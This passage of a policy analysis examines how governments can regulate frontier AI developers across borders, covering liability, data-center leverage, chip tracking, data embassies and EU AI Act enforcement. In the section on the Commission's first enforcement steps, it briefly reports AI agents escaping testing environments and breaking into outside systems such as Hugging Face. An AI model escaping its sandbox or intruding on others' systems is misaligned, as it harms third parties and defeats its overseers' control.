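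Investigators can also search a company's local offices. In February 2026 French police searched X's Paris office in an investigation that included its chatbot, Grok. Prosecutors also summoned Musk, but only to a "voluntary" interview. British investigators with a warrant could likewise search Google's laboratory in King's Cross and question people there. Now that the leadership has moved, those people may know less about why Google made a particular decision on Gemini.

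### Personal liability and local representatives

Legislators can make an executive's location matter less by requiring companies to name in advance someone who will answer for them. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, when Ofcom demands information from a company, it can require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure that it complies. If the company then commits an offense, such as giving false information, the manager commits one too unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The most serious of these offenses carry up to two years in prison. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to disobey certain Ofcom orders on protecting children, and managers can be guilty too if they consented to the offense or caused it through neglect.

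Google's move makes it somewhat harder for Britain to prosecute the senior managers responsible for Gemini. The act defines a senior manager as someone with a significant role in deciding how the relevant business is run, or in running it. For Gemini, more of those people now work in Mountain View and fewer in London. The offenses can cover conduct abroad, but British police can't arrest anyone in California. Britain would have to request extradition, and its treaty with the United States requires the conduct to be a crime punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries. Lying to a regulator might meet that test, but failing to follow a British order on children's safety probably would not. The effect is small for now, because the act covers Gemini only partly and most managers of Google's larger services, such as Search and YouTube, already worked in the United States.

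A law can also require a foreign company to appoint someone local. Under the EU AI Act, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. Some open-source models are exempt. The representative keeps the model's technical documents available for regulators and answers their questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the EU's AI Office why. If Pellam sold its models in the EU, it would need such a representative wherever its chief executive lived.

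A representative may do little more than pass on messages, depending on what the law makes them liable for. In 2021 the High Court in London dismissed a claim against a company that represented a foreign business under data protection law, ruling that the representative was not liable for the foreign business's breaches. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, does allow regulators to hold the representative liable. India went further in 2021 by requiring large social media companies to employ a compliance officer who lives in India and can be prosecuted if the company fails in its duties.

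The stricter laws give a government more leverage, but they put the risk on someone who may have no say in the company's decisions. A compliance officer in Delhi, for example, cannot retrain a model. The threat works only if the company wants to protect the officer or needs someone in the post to stay in the market. If neither is true, it can close the office, as X did. Such laws can replace some of the leverage a government loses when executives leave, but the executives still make their decisions abroad.

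### Influence without legal force

Much of Britain's influence over DeepMind was informal rather than legal. Ministers and officials could meet the person who ran the laboratory without flying abroad and get to know him over years, and people could move between his staff and theirs. This informal influence may be what Britain lost in August 2026, but it is much harder to measure than a fine.

The best evidence that distance weakens oversight comes from finance. *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?* (Kedia and Rajgopal, 2011) found that the US securities regulator was more likely to investigate companies near its offices, and that those companies were less likely to have to correct their accounts. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after a federal supervisor closed a field office, the banks it had supervised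 from there took on more debt and became more likely to fail than similar banks elsewhere. The second study is stronger evidence because the supervisor moved, not the banks.

Both studies concern regulators that have the power to inspect and work inside one country. A safety institute without that power might depend even more on personal contact, since it has nothing else to rely on. Alternatively, distance might matter less, because the institute mostly needs access to a model, which a developer can grant over the internet. Neither argument has been tested.

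Google's experience suggests that distance matters inside a company. Its researchers found it hard to make decisions across two continents, and London leaders lost influence after Kavukcuoglu moved to headquarters. If colleagues had that much trouble, British officials could expect to have some too. But Hassabis had been handing over his work on Gemini for years, so Kavukcuoglu might have gained just as much influence if he had stayed in London.

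Other evidence suggests that where executives live matters less than a government's power over their companies. Hassabis lived in London, but he wanted a proposed body for testing frontier models to answer to the US government. He had spent months discussing the plan with the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials. The US government had recently shown that it could freeze a developer's models overnight, and Britain had no comparable power. AISI's voluntary agreements covered developers whose chief executives had never worked in London, so those developers evidently had reasons to cooperate that did not depend on living nearby.

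Staff who move between a company and a government can bring trust and technical knowledge with them. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, which suggests a nearby laboratory helps with recruitment, but Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, in California. A local pool of researchers can also outlast one company's presence. Several of DeepMind's London scientists have left for Anthropic, which has been expanding in the city, and DeepMind's chief experience officer plans to join CuspAI, a London start-up. The British government can still hire from that pool even if Google's laboratory becomes less important.

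Close relationships can also make a government less willing to criticize a company. When Google DeepMind and the British government agreed to work more closely in December 2025, Fortune asked whether AISI could stay objective about DeepMind's models. The company's director of responsibility did not answer directly, but said the research agreement was separate from the company's other dealings with AISI.

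British officials can still meet Hassabis in King's Cross. As chair, he can explain Google's thinking and argue the officials' case to Kavukcuoglu, but he can no longer promise on his own authority that Google will delay a model. Kavukcuoglu has that authority. He may know many of the same officials because he spent more than a decade at DeepMind, but it is unclear whether he will take their calls as readily from Mountain View.

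## Does it matter where the data centers are?

Governments have more physical power over a data center than over any other part of an AI company, because nobody can move it out of their reach. A host country can often stop the computing on its soil but not change the model or prevent its use, because the developer usually keeps copies elsewhere.

### What a host can do to the building

Before construction, a government can refuse permission or make the company wait for electricity. In 2022 Ireland's grid operator indicated that it was unlikely to connect new data centers around Dublin before 2028. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries and estimates that a year's delay would cost one in the United States about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. A government that can offer quick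 approval can therefore ask for something in return. The paper's examples are clean energy, investment in the grid and tax commitments, but a government could also ask for access to the models.

Developers can choose between jurisdictions even within one country. American companies already build data centers in friendly states to avoid hostile ones, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues call "jurisdictional arbitrage".

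Once a data center is running, the government can send inspectors and demand reports. The EU requires operators of all but small data centers to report their energy and water use every year. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government the location and computing power of their largest computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters, but they need the developer's records or cooperation to find out whether the chips are training a dangerous model or ranking videos.

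A government can also cut the power or take the machines. Under a 2025 Texas law, the grid operator can cut off large new electricity users, including data centers, during an emergency. In 2019 German police raided CyberBunker, a data center that hosted criminal marketplaces, and seized hundreds of servers. If country C seized Pellam's servers, it would have the chips and perhaps an encrypted copy of the weights. Pellam would lose computing capacity, which could hurt it badly, but it could still run the model anywhere else with suitable chips.

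### Training a model and serving it to customers

Training a frontier model uses a huge number of chips for weeks or months. During that time, C can regulate the training as conduct on its own territory and enforce its rules by stopping the work. Pellam could resume abroad from a saved copy, but only if it found a comparable cluster with spare capacity. When training ends, the weights can leave the country the same day, and C's power over how Pellam made them is of little further use.

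Pellam's third move was to train its next model outside C, and a copyright case shows how much that can matter. Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company that makes an image generator, for training on its photographs without permission. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any had taken place in Britain. The High Court then rejected the argument that the finished model was an infringing copy. British copyright law did not cover training on servers abroad, even though the company was based in London.

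Legislators can avoid this problem by making a rule apply when a model is sold. The EU AI Act requires a developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model.

Inference, the work of answering customers' requests, runs around the clock, often in many data centers across several countries. If C shuts one down, the developer loses capacity, but it still has the model and can send some of the requests elsewhere. C can disrupt inference for as long as the data center operates, but doing so would mostly reduce the developer's revenue.

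### The landlord and the tenant

Many frontier developers do not own the data centers they use. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a data project from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their compute. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google.

The company C can give orders to is therefore usually the operator. C can tell it to close Pellam's account, but the operator cannot explain how Pellam tested its model and may not know which model is running. Pellam might have no staff in C, because a user of AI chips "can dial in remotely", as the compute researcher Lennart Heim put it in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

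US rules limit which chips Chinese developers can import, which gives them a reason to use data centers abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes a developer interested mainly in serving its models from Europe, though it also asked about training. In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that US export controls generally allowed Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China, with restrictions on certain uses and users. Whether Washington should treat remote access as an export is a question of US law. Either way, the European host country would have jurisdiction over the building but might know very little about the tenant.

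### Where the chips are and who owns them

The most recent figures, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), are based on customs records and data on domestic production. They show that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give similar shares of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025: about 75% in the United States, 14% in China and less than 5% in the EU.

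The figures for China are the least certain, because smugglers misreport their shipments to customs. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about a third of all the compute in China, but the true number could be less than half or more than twice that estimate.

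Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Epoch AI gets these numbers by estimating how many chips each manufacturer has sold, converting them into H100 equivalents and dividing them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It then runs simulations to show how uncertain each share is. It counts rented chips as the cloud company's, and some chips are counted weeks or months before anyone switches them on. The estimates leave out location, so chips in a Microsoft data center in Sweden are counted the same way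 as chips in Iowa. Ownership also doesn't show what the chips are used for. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that most AI compute was probably not going to the leading frontier developers.

A country can be home to the companies that own data centers, the data centers themselves, both or neither. Liu and Turobov (2026) make the same distinction in *AI supply chain country report* for the whole supply chain, from minerals to finished models. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they track, while operations in Switzerland account for one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam hold one, while operations in Vietnam account for four. They warn that neither headquarters nor location alone establishes government control.

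### Could a host country use its data centers as leverage?

Most countries will never be home to a frontier developer, but some could host a developer's data centers. In the 2026 essay *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that hosting them would give middle-sized democracies real bargaining power. Leicht published the essay after the Pentagon moved to cut Anthropic off from defense work.

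He argues that if a group of countries could take 10% of the world's inference compute offline, the shortage would raise the price of compute worldwide, even if those countries had been using most of that compute themselves. He compares them to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, whose single-digit shares of world supply have often helped them resist pressure from great powers. The compute has to be serving frontier models, because switching off the French government's own data centers would not affect global markets.

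Hosting would also help a country hold a developer to a contract. Suppose Pellam promises C access to its newest model and then, under pressure from its home government, withholds it. C could respond by stopping Pellam's data center, so Pellam would stand to lose more by breaking the promise than it would from a lawsuit.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept the comparison with OPEC and think even a single-digit share of compute could be enough, though they add that domestic compute "does not guarantee sovereignty over AI". Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, similarly predicts that foreigners would "think twice" before cutting off a continent with a meaningful share of compute. But that prediction is about compute the continent owns, and American companies own much of the compute in Europe.

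A problem for Leicht is that all countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. To take 10% of the world's compute offline, countries with more than half of that 18% would have to act together, and the EU could not do it alone.

Oil is also an imperfect comparison. A country that stops pumping still has its oil, whereas an idle chip earns nothing and is out of date within a few years. At current prices, a 100-megawatt data center with recent chips can bring in nearly $200 million a month, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. However, importers can store months of oil but nobody can stockpile AI services, so a sudden cut in compute would hurt importers sooner than a cut in oil.

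Leicht claims that a host would not risk losing the compute it needs to run the models it already has access to. This is doubtful if a foreign company owns the data center. The owner can lock out users, delete the weights and stop software updates remotely, and if it is American, the US government may be able to order it to do so. C can shut the data center down, but it may not be able to keep it running for its own use. If C took over the building, its engineers might get the chips to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but they would not have the frontier model that C wanted.

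A host country's power over a data center is also limited because companies can move their computing elsewhere. The World Bank describes compute as highly tradable across borders. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin, 2026), models 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12–20%, because chips make up most of it and cost about the same everywhere. Modest worries about regulation or trust can therefore cancel out the advantage of cheap power. A host country that threatens to switch off a data center may get what it wants but lose the next data center to another country.

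Rerouting takes time if the other data centers are full. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. During a shortage, a host country could have roughly two years in which the developer had no other place to run its work. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power passes from a foreign investor to its host once the investor has put its money into a mine or an oil field. His theory fits data centers only for a while, because operators replace the chips every three to six years.

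The US government can interfere with those replacements by refusing export licenses. Leicht expects Washington to react "restrictively and punitively" if allies seem to be taking its AI companies away. He suggests that the allies present the project as buying American, and that the US government keep the right to set some limits. This might get the data centers built, but it is hard to see how the hosts could then use them against American wishes.

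Leicht told 80,000 Hours in an interview that developers would probably like to depend less on a single country and its politics, but could not wait four years for a data center. His benchmark was 18 to 24 months, and the typical project in Britain takes 34. The Gulf states build faster but are more dangerous. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. In *Building liberal compute*, Grimm uses those attacks to argue that Europe should host American companies' compute.

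Leicht wrote in an earlier essay that data centers were "unattractive business for most middle powers" because richer or larger countries would outcompete them. His later argument is more about power than profit, so the two views are consistent. But a government that builds data centers for leverage may have to accept a poor return.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the country that leads in deploying compute around the world has the leverage, rather than the countries that host it. For now, the ownership figures support that view. A developer is probably more reluctant to cut off a country that hosts its data centers. But hosting is less useful for enforcing safety rules, because developers know that few governments would shut down a billion-dollar data center over a late test report.

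### Rules that follow the chips

The United States has tried to regulate compute itself, wherever it is. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, as banks do, and to report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule by the end of 2025.

The government would learn from such checks who is paying and how much compute they use, but little about what the model can do. A customer could also use a front company to hide its identity or divide its work among providers. If Pellam rented compute in C from an American cloud company, the company would report to the US government, and C's government would learn nothing unless C passed a similar law for operators in its territory.

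Another proposal is to make chips report their location. In one version, a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location, and the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way to show whether anyone has diverted them. Location signals are only one option. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 would also let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections, and would give the department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, worries that operators could move chips before an inspection they knew was coming.

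The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, that the company could meet them. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill.

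Location checks would help the United States find smuggled chips, but they would not show who was using a chip that was still in its authorized location, so they would miss a developer renting it from another continent.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, went furthest. It put few limits on chip exports to 18 close allies, kept a near ban on exports to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and capped exports to everyone else. A large cloud company from the United States or an allied country could get a general authorization to build data centers in the capped countries, but it had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one capped country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

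These limits would have reduced the leverage that Leicht describes, because no capped country could have hosted more than a small part of any one authorized company's compute. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, also expected large US cloud companies to take over some of the deployments planned by others, which would have put more of the chips abroad under American companies' control. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the rule would hurt countries such as Malaysia, India and Saudi Arabia, whose AI plans depended on getting more compute, and could push them toward Chinese technology.

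On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the administration turned to narrower measures against diversion to China, with closer scrutiny of Malaysia and Thailand.

### Data embassies

Some host countries try to attract data centers by promising to use less of their power. In a data embassy, a foreign country's law governs the data, much as a diplomatic mission is protected from local authorities. The law firm Reed Smith traces the idea to a 2017 agreement under which Estonia keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg. Computer Weekly reported that Bahrain passed a law in 2018 extending the principle to commercial cloud customers.

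Saudi Arabia published a more ambitious draft, the Global AI Hub Law, on April 14, 2025. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes three kinds of hub. A foreign government would run a private hub for its own use, under its own law and a treaty with Saudi Arabia. A company would run an extended hub under the law of a foreign government that had made such a treaty. A virtual hub would belong to a Saudi-registered provider, and the law of each customer's home country would govern that customer's data. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) notes that a hub could be a whole data center or a physically separate section of one.

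Private hubs would have the strongest protection under Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law. According to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*, the hosted data would be inviolable and appointed staff would have legal immunity.

Virtual hubs would be more useful to foreign regulators. A court in a customer's home country could issue a binding order about data stored in Saudi Arabia, and the Saudi authorities would help enforce it. Saudi Arabia would in effect consent to foreign enforcement in advance. If Pellam's customers in D used a virtual hub, a court in D could obtain their data without a long dispute like the one the United States had with Microsoft over emails stored in Ireland.

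As the host, Saudi Arabia would keep control of the land and electricity. Its cabinet could end an agreement or approval to protect national security, or if diplomatic relations with the foreign country broke down. A foreign government that relied on a hub in a crisis would therefore depend on Saudi goodwill when that goodwill was least certain.

Computer Weekly reported that some analysts had expected the law to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted American chips, because the data centers would be under foreign law. But in May 2025, while the law was still a draft, Nvidia announced a deal to supply 18,000 advanced chips. Saudi Arabia had not enacted the law by May 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

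The draft concerns whose law governs data and, despite its title, contains no rules for AI. A hub that trained a frontier model would therefore be subject to the foreign country's requirements for training, and many countries have none.

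## Can a government regulate a developer that has nothing on its soil?

Pellam has customers in country D but no office, staff or servers. D can still make rules for what Pellam sells there and enforce them as long as Pellam wants to keep selling. The EU has few frontier developers and hosts little of the world's AI compute, so it has tied its rules for AI models to market access.

### What the EU AI Act asks of a foreign developer

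Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any developer that places a general-purpose AI model, free or paid, on the EU market, even if the developer is based elsewhere. A separate clause covers foreign companies whose AI systems (products built on models) produce output used in the EU. The duties for models themselves begin only when a developer places a model on the EU market.

A developer in San Francisco has the same duties as one in Paris. Under the adopted text, as published by the Council of the EU, each must document how it trained and tested its model, give technical information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

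A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative, which has to verify that the developer has met its obligations and keep the paperwork for ten years. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can write to the representative instead of the developer. Friedl (2025) notes that EU law on medical devices uses the same arrangement. Developers can hire a firm for the job, so they can have a representative without any staff in Europe.

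The act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable of causing large-scale harm. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which frontier models generally exceed. Developers of models in this group must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" against attack, so a company that sells a model in Paris may have to meet EU security requirements at a data center in Texas.

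Only the Commission can enforce these duties, so a developer cannot change its regulator under the AI Act's model rules by moving its European office from Paris to Dublin. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, the country where a company has its main European office usually takes the lead in supervising it, and many American technology companies chose Ireland.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and information. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself and require access to it, including its source code. It can then require a developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) summarizes these powers. None of them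 requires an inspector to travel, because a developer can give officials in Brussels access to a model over the internet.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, for ignoring or misleading investigators, or for refusing access to a model.

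### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as a representative for developers. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

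Several developers had by then lost control of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model broke into the systems of three outside organizations. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

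On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

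Publicly reported enforcement has therefore consisted of questions and warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic have cooperated, which is encouraging for the EU, but both have offices as well as customers in Europe, so their cooperation does not show what a developer with no presence there at all would do.

The AI Office is also small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for all the office's AI safety staff. The office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). This could be especially useful for overseeing developers whose staff all work abroad, although the EU would struggle to protect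 an employee in California from being fired for using it.

A developer that breaks the rules and then leaves may still face a fine years later. Draft rules described by Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

### When leaving is cheaper than complying

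Suppose that Pellam's worldwide turnover is €20 billion and that D has copied the EU's fines. D can then fine Pellam at most 3% of its turnover, or €600 million. Suppose also that a quarter of Pellam's revenue from D is profit, after deducting the costs it would save by leaving, and that complying with D's rules costs €50 million a year.

| | D is a large market | D is a small market |
|---|---|---|
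| Pellam's yearly revenue in D | €4 billion | €40 million |
| Yearly profit it would lose by leaving | €1 billion | €10 million |
| Yearly cost of complying | €50 million | €50 million |
| Maximum fine | €600 million | €600 million |
| Cheaper choice | Comply | Leave |

In the large market, leaving would make sense only if compliance cost more than €1 billion a year. Staying and breaking the rules would save Pellam €50 million a year, so it would be profitable only if the yearly chance of a maximum fine were below about one in twelve. Breaking the rules would be even less attractive if D could also order the model off the market, as the EU can.

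In the small market, Pellam saves €40 million a year by leaving. The maximum fine is 60 times its yearly profit there, which strongly discourages it from breaking the rules but gives it no reason to stay. A small country therefore can't make up for its size by setting very large fines. It might do better to copy a larger market's rules. If the tests and documents Pellam prepares for the EU also satisfied D, the extra cost of complying in D might fall to €5 million, and Pellam would stay.

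The calculation changes if a rule affects the product everywhere. If D required Pellam to retrain its model, or to delay a release that competitors were about to match, the cost could be far more than €50 million. Sam Altman suggested in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the act. A company can also withdraw partially, by keeping its older models on sale and holding back a new one.

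### How often developers hold models back

GovAI, a British research organization, has counted how often this happens. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which it published in June 2026, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared release dates in the EU and the UK with those in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference.

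Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, with about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The delays rarely affected the model that ranked highest at the time, and never did in the UK. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, but software developers there could use the model through its programming interface from the start.

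The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had another main cause, such as a shortage of compute or missing language support. The percentages imply about 41 cases in the EU and 26 in the UK, so the total appears to count a model twice if its developer held it back in both places.

The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the act's rules for models applied only in the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

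The comparison with Britain is the most informative part, because British and EU data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, a government could avoid some delays without weakening its rules by explaining them to developers sooner.

The attributions deserve some caution because a company that isn't ready to launch in Europe may prefer to blame regulators, and researchers working from public statements cannot easily tell whether this has happened. One of the researchers, John Lidiard, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider delays when they design AI rules. That is reasonable, but a rule that causes a delay can also be working as intended if the developer spends the time fixing a problem.

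Delays have become less common, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Developers apparently consider the European market worth the trouble. The study suggests that US national security policy may now be a greater obstacle for Europeans than their own regulation, citing the US export controls that led Anthropic to pull two models.

### The fines Clearview ignored

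A company with nothing to lose in a market can behave differently. Clearview AI, based in New York, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Many of the photographs show Europeans. EU data protection law covers foreign companies that monitor the behavior of people in the EU, even if they sell nothing there.

Clearview had no European headquarters, so no single country took the lead and each regulator could act alone. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with the French order, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million, and by late 2025 none of the four regulators had announced collecting any of it.

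Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by pointing out that it had no place of business or customers in the EU, and called the decision "unenforceable". So far, it has largely been right about collection of the fine. European regulators would have to collect in the United States, where courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign fines.

Clearview contested a British fine of £7.5 million, imposed in May 2022. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the British regulator had no jurisdiction, because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities were outside the scope of the law. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on October 7, 2025. It held that having foreign governments as clients doesn't exempt a private company from British data protection law. It also held that collecting and indexing people's images for clients to search was related closely enough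 to monitoring those people's behavior for the law to apply.

The Upper Tribunal then sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider the rest of Clearview's appeal. After more than three years, the regulator had established that Britain's rules applied to Clearview, but it still had not collected the fine, and Britain had almost no power to enforce those rules against the company.

European governments have had more success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using the tool. The Dutch regulator warned that any Dutch organization using the tool could expect a heavy fine, and said it was investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. A criminal case could eventually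 make travel to Europe risky for those managers.

Clearview conceded more in the United States, where it is based. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit brought under an Illinois biometric data law and agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide.

### Why DeepSeek had more to lose

Italy had a stronger position against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose chatbot became popular in January 2025. On January 28 the Italian data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

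DeepSeek had no more presence in Italy than Clearview, and its legal argument was similar. But it had Italian users, and it reached many of them through the app stores of Apple and Google, American companies that do a great deal of business in Italy. A regulator can put pressure on an app store even when it can't reach the developer. Berlin's data protection commissioner tried this in June 2025 by reporting DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which obliged them to review it.

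Many people in Italy could still use DeepSeek's website despite the Italian order, but the company did become more cooperative. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a case about whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its chatbot could produce false information. It closed the case around the end of the year, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's recommendation and resumed them in April, after revising its privacy policy.

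These concessions were cheap. A developer that will rewrite a privacy notice to keep its users might still refuse to postpone its best model.

### American states and developers elsewhere

The American states that regulate frontier AI have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a developer can be in one state and its customers in another. California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026 (eTrade for all). Its definition of a frontier developer is based on using more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and doesn't mention where the developer is. Most of the law's duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

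New York's legislature was more explicit. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 covered only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. This limit would exclude very few models, because almost any model with customers in New York operates there in part. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

Illinois's SB 315 also regulates large frontier developers and will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Illinois will depend on these auditors to examine work that mostly happens in other states. A developer could refuse them access, but it would be breaking the law in a state with more than 12 million potential customers.

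The US Constitution limits how far one state can regulate business in another, but the limit is looser than it once seemed. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pigs lived in other states. A state that sets conditions for AI models sold to its residents can rely on that decision, but its case is weaker if the developer sells nothing there.

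American states can also enforce their laws against each other's companies more easily than countries can, because they generally have to honor one another's court judgments. An old exception for penalties leaves some doubt about whether this applies to fines. But Illinois would find it no easier than Italy to enforce its laws against a developer in China with no American assets.

The fines are too small to drive developers away. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with Pellam's turnover takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. If these laws change what developers do, it will be because of what developers must publish and the bad publicity they would get for breaking the law.

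### Models that never go on sale

Rules based on sales have little effect on a model that a developer uses only internally. Suppose Pellam trains its most capable model, uses it in country B to write software and do AI research, and sells only older models in the EU. The new model could help Pellam's staff build something dangerous, or it could escape and attack computers in Europe, but Pellam has not made it available in the EU.

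The EU AI Act covers some internal deployment. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

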